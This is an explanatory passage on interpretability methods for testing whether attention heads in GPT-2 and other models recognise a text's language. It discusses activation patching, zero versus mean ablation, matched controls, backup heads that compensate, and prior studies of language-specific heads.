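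Some gap may remain even if the hypothesis is right, because a head that attends mostly to stopwords mainly averages tokens like "und" and "der", and their mean differs from the mean of all German tokens. Weighting the means by the head's typical attention would correct for this.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Patching the broad heads moves the neuron and the full stop, and removing the language direction cancels this | Early heads average language evidence and the model uses it |
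| Only the narrow heads have an effect, in texts where nearby words reveal the language | The model recognises short phrases |
| The neuron moves but the full stop does not | The evidence arrives, but this prediction does not depend on it, or other components compensate |
| The patch still works after removal of the direction | The heads carry topic, or carry language along other directions |
| No head has an effect alone, but all six together do | The evidence is spread over several heads |

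### Rival explanations

A head may average evidence from a token's neighbours, or it may respond to particular sequences, such as "für die". Shuffling the neighbours helps distinguish these possibilities because it destroys the sequences but leaves an average almost unchanged. Replacing the neighbours a few at a time is more informative. If a head attends equally to 50 tokens, replacing any ten English tokens with equally informative German ones should produce a fifth of the full effect. A detector for a particular sequence would not respond until the sequence was complete, and would then respond strongly.

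A block of German words should have less effect the farther it is from "die", following each head's positional kernel. The effect should shrink slowly for broad heads and almost at once for narrow ones. If heads take a plain average, five German neighbours should have as much effect as 50. A weaker effect with five would support the idea that attention to the start token preserves some information about text length.

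Topic is harder to exclude, because German text is more often about Germany. A two-by-two design separates topic from language by using a German and an English text about Berlin, and another such pair about baseball. A language signal should change with the language in both pairs. Early heads can be sensitive to kinds of words. *The Self-Hating Attention Head* describes a head in GPT-2's second layer that attends from "dog" to other animals, but not to another "dog". Translating the neighbours keeps the animals in the text, although GPT-2 may recognise their German names less reliably.

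English and German both use the Latin alphabet, so script is less of a clue than it would be between English and Thai, but a head could still recognise German from "ü" and "ß". Test texts can easily avoid these letters. A head might also respond to the many rare word pieces in German text, which would make it a detector of non-English text in general. Dutch neighbours can be used to check this, because GPT-2 also breaks Dutch words into pieces. If values from Dutch tokens change the neuron's activation as much as German ones do, the head is not specifically a German detector.

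### Controls of the right size and content

The usual control for a patch is to repeat it with randomly chosen heads from the same layer. This control can be too easy to pass if patching those heads changes the model's internal state much less. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, patching head 26 changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities by 0.153, while patching the control head changed it by at most 0.00008. But the control patch displaced the internal state only about 4.4% as far. If effects were proportional to displacement, the control patch should still have produced a change of about 0.007, so head 26 seems to be special. A control head with a similarly large displacement would have tested this more directly.

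Embeddings may vary little along a random direction, in which case removing it hardly changes them. A fairer control for removing the language direction is to remove another direction along which the embeddings vary as much, such as one that separates cookery from sport.

Patching experiments also need a control for the donor text, which supplies the patched values. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that Gemma-3-4B translates well in one direction and badly in another. They patched the residual stream at the last prompt token of the bad run, comparing four kinds of donor: the good run of the same sentence, the good run of a different sentence, the average over all good runs, and the difference between the average good and bad runs. The first three replaced the original values, while the difference was added to them.

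When the good direction was into English, all four donors began to switch the output to English at the same depth. Between layers 15 and 16 of 34, the gain on a 100-point measure of overlap with the English reference translation rose from about 8 to 28.5 points, whether the donor was the same sentence or a different one. The patch at that depth therefore supplied English in general, not the content of the sentence. One layer later, the same sentence became the better donor, with a gain of 36.1 points against 31.8. A specific target language other than English emerged only around layer 24. These results concern the language the model writes, and the patches covered the whole residual stream instead of single heads.

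The same comparison would be useful for the test at "die". Values from an unrelated German text of the same length should change the neuron's activation about as much as values from a German translation of the English text. If only the translation has this effect, the heads carry something more specific than language. Values from another English text should have no consistent effect.

### Zero ablation and mean ablation

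Ablating the candidate heads tests whether the model needs them. Zero ablation can give very different results from mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. A head's output often includes a constant part that later components may rely on, and only zero ablation removes it.

Suppose the attention heads add 5 to a German neuron's input in German text and 3 in English text, and the neuron outputs the amount by which its total input exceeds 3.5.

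| What the heads supply | Output at a neutral word (own signal 0) | Output at a German-leaning word (own signal 2) |
|---|---|---|
| German context, 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| English context, 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Zero ablation, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over both languages, 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Zero ablation of the heads silences the neuron even at a German-leaning word in English text, where it would normally respond. A researcher might conclude that the heads had carried the word's own signal, when the ablation had only pushed the neuron far below its threshold. Replacing the heads' output with its mean over both languages removes the difference between the languages but keeps the constant part of the output. A mean over English texts alone supplies evidence for English.

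*How VLMs Plan What's Next* compared the methods on the 16 output-language heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Setting the heads to their English averages turned every German, French and Chinese answer into English. Zeroing them did so in 62.7% of runs on one task and 23.7% on another.

An ablation can also damage abilities unrelated to the one being tested. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) replaced the outputs of the heads that contributed most to translation with their averages over translation prompts. This lowered translation quality about twice as much as ablating random heads, but it also made the models worse at judging whether sentences were acceptable and at answering multiple-choice questions, tasks that involve only one language. Ablating the contextual heads of GPT-2 would similarly remove topic information, so a higher loss on German text would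 be weak evidence that these heads detect language. The full-stop test at "die" is narrower, especially if the ablation is limited to that position.

### When other heads compensate

Ablating a head may have little effect even if the head matters, because other components already carry the same evidence or change their output in response. Lad and colleagues found that transformers kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy after the removal of one layer or the swapping of two neighbouring layers, though the first layer was an exception.

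Zeroing the 16 language heads in Qwen3-VL-8B turned 99.6% of German answers and 88.4% of French answers into English, but no Chinese ones. The researchers then searched for other heads that mattered once those 16 were zeroed.

| Heads zeroed | Chinese runs that switch to English |
|---|---|
| 16 language heads | 0% |
| 64 further heads | 0% |
| Both sets | 90% |
| 16 language heads and 64 random ones | 0% |

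Either set of heads alone is enough to keep the answer in Chinese. Zeroing only one set would have suggested that it plays no role in Chinese, and testing only German would not have revealed a backup.

Heads in GPT-2's first layer run in parallel on the same embeddings, so ablating one doesn't change the output of the others. The layer's neurons come directly after the heads. When one ablates a contextual head and measures a first-layer neuron, the other heads therefore contribute exactly what they did before. They may carry the same evidence, which one can add up from the weights, but they can't contribute more to compensate. Components from the second layer on can compensate, and this can affect the full-stop probability, which is a good reason to measure the neuron as well as the prediction.

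### Heads that matter for a particular language

The broadest search for language heads is *Focusing on Language*, by Xin Liu and colleagues. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $m_h$, which is 1 in the normal model, and calculated how the loss $L$ on Wikipedia text in one language responds to small changes in the gate. A head's importance score for that language is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|m_h \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right].$$

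The second factor is 1 when strengthening the head would lower the loss and 0 otherwise, so only helpful heads can get a nonzero score. The score estimates the effect of removing a head without removing all 1,024 heads of Aya-23-8B one by one. But it extrapolates from tiny changes, which can mislead if a neuron's threshold lies between a tiny change and full removal.

Liu and colleagues then switched off the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding heads that were important for all languages. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better.

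| Model and language | Intact | Random heads off | Language heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, German | 6.26 | 6.47 | 9.04 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

Performance in almost every language fell most when that language's own heads were removed. The high-scoring heads were mainly in the lower layers, where the hypothesis places its heads. This is the only one of the large head studies whose results point to those layers.

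Predicting German text requires both reading and writing German, so the scores do not separate the two. Two experiments show that the heads affect both. In one, the prompt gave a woman's profession in two languages, naming a different profession in each, and asked in English what her profession was. Strengthening the heads for the first language, or switching off those for the second, made the models choose the first language's answer about 10 percentage points more often. The question was always in English, so this result has more to do with reading. In the other experiment, Mistral-7B summarised articles, often in English regardless of the article's language. Switching off 5% of its English heads raised the share of Vietnamese articles it summarised in Vietnamese from 35% to 100%, which is an effect on writing.

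A head that averages language evidence might not appear in the language-specific sets. It would carry evidence for German, French and English through the same value-output circuit, so it would be useful in all three. Liu and colleagues put heads like this in a separate, general group. Switching off the general heads of Aya-23-8B, about 1% of the total, lowered its average summary score from 78.5 to 66.2 and made some outputs repetitive or meaningless. Switching off random heads lowered the score only to 77.7. The damage from switching off the general heads is too broad to show whether any of them helps to recognise the language.

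Other studies place language heads at different depths. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that the strongest language-specific heads of Llama 3.1 8B lie around layers 12 to 20 for widely used languages such as German and Hindi, and in layers 28 to 31 for languages with little training data. It does not separate input from output either. In *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), which studies multi-step questions, patching feed-forward layers had nearly the same effect for all 20 ordered pairs of languages. The effect of patching attention varied between pairs, mainly from the middle layers onwards. The study also lists heads that serve all languages and heads that serve one, and the two lists don't overlap because of how it defined them.

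Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, masked heads one at a time in a compressed version of Aya-23-8B and asked the model 500 reading-comprehension questions in English and the same 500 in Hindi. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Naufil sorted the heads by whether masking them affected answers in only English, only Hindi, both languages or neither. The last group may include backups that matter only when other heads are masked. The prompts told the model to answer in the language of the passage, so the test can't separate heads that help the model read a language from heads that help it write in that language.

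The sorting is also fragile. In one example, masking any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, produced the same wrong answer ("soluble" instead of "insoluble uranium compounds"). The model was probably close to a tie on that question, so almost any disturbance could have changed its answer. With 500 questions, a few such near-ties are enough to make a head look specific to English. Naufil tested only layers 20 to 32, so the results have no bearing on early heads.

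### Heads that set the output language

The clearest results concern the language a model writes. In their translation experiments, Lasnier and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average output from correct prompts. Averaging removes the content of individual sentences, much as Qian and Scherrer's average donor does. In Gemma-3-4B, the two most important language heads were head 7 of layer 17, halfway through the model, and head 0 of layer 24, about two thirds of the way through. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, the language heads mostly differed from the heads that preserve meaning. The top 5% of each kind had an overlap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical sets).

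When Gemma-3-12B translated from English, zeroing 1% of its language heads made it lose the target language, while zeroing random heads did not. When it translated into English, the output stayed English even with the language heads zeroed, because English is the model's default. A test of language recognition could show the same asymmetry. Ablating heads on English text may have no effect if the model assumes English anyway, but giving them values from German text should have an effect whether or not it does.

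In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) located output-language heads by translating the text before a passage and leaving the passage unchanged. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out for French included head 17 of layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 of layer 30. Translating the context resembles the first step of the test at "die", but they measured the probability of the passage's first token, which depends on the language the model is about to write. The heads they found are also late in the model.

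The 16 language heads of Qwen3-VL-8B are also late, in layers 19 to 35 of 36. They act through the final feed-forward layers. When the researchers patched the heads but held the last three feed-forward layers at their original values, the language changed in only 0.9% of cases. Language and meaning are less separate in the smaller 2-billion-parameter version, where patching 16 heads changed the language but kept the meaning in 23.7% of cases and copied the whole word from the other run in 55.7%.

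The best layer for an intervention in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the output language of seven models by adding a language direction to their internal vectors, and the best layer depended on the model, the language pair and which of the two languages was the target.

Qwen3-VL-8B also provides indirect evidence of early recognition. To find out what kept the Chinese answers Chinese, the researchers zeroed the 16 output-language heads and replaced the residual stream at the last prompt token with that from a run with an English question about the same image. From layer 4 on, this moved the answer most of the way to English. Setting that vector to its English average at layer 8 switched 89% of Chinese runs to English when the 16 heads were also zeroed, and none when they were intact. Information about the question's language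 had therefore reached the last token within the first few layers, long before the 16 heads. If that token is the same in every language, only attention can have brought the information there. The researchers found no single head that moved the answer far, so several early heads may carry the information together. They did not identify these heads or test whether they average many tokens. A value patch in the first few layers could test for this averaging.
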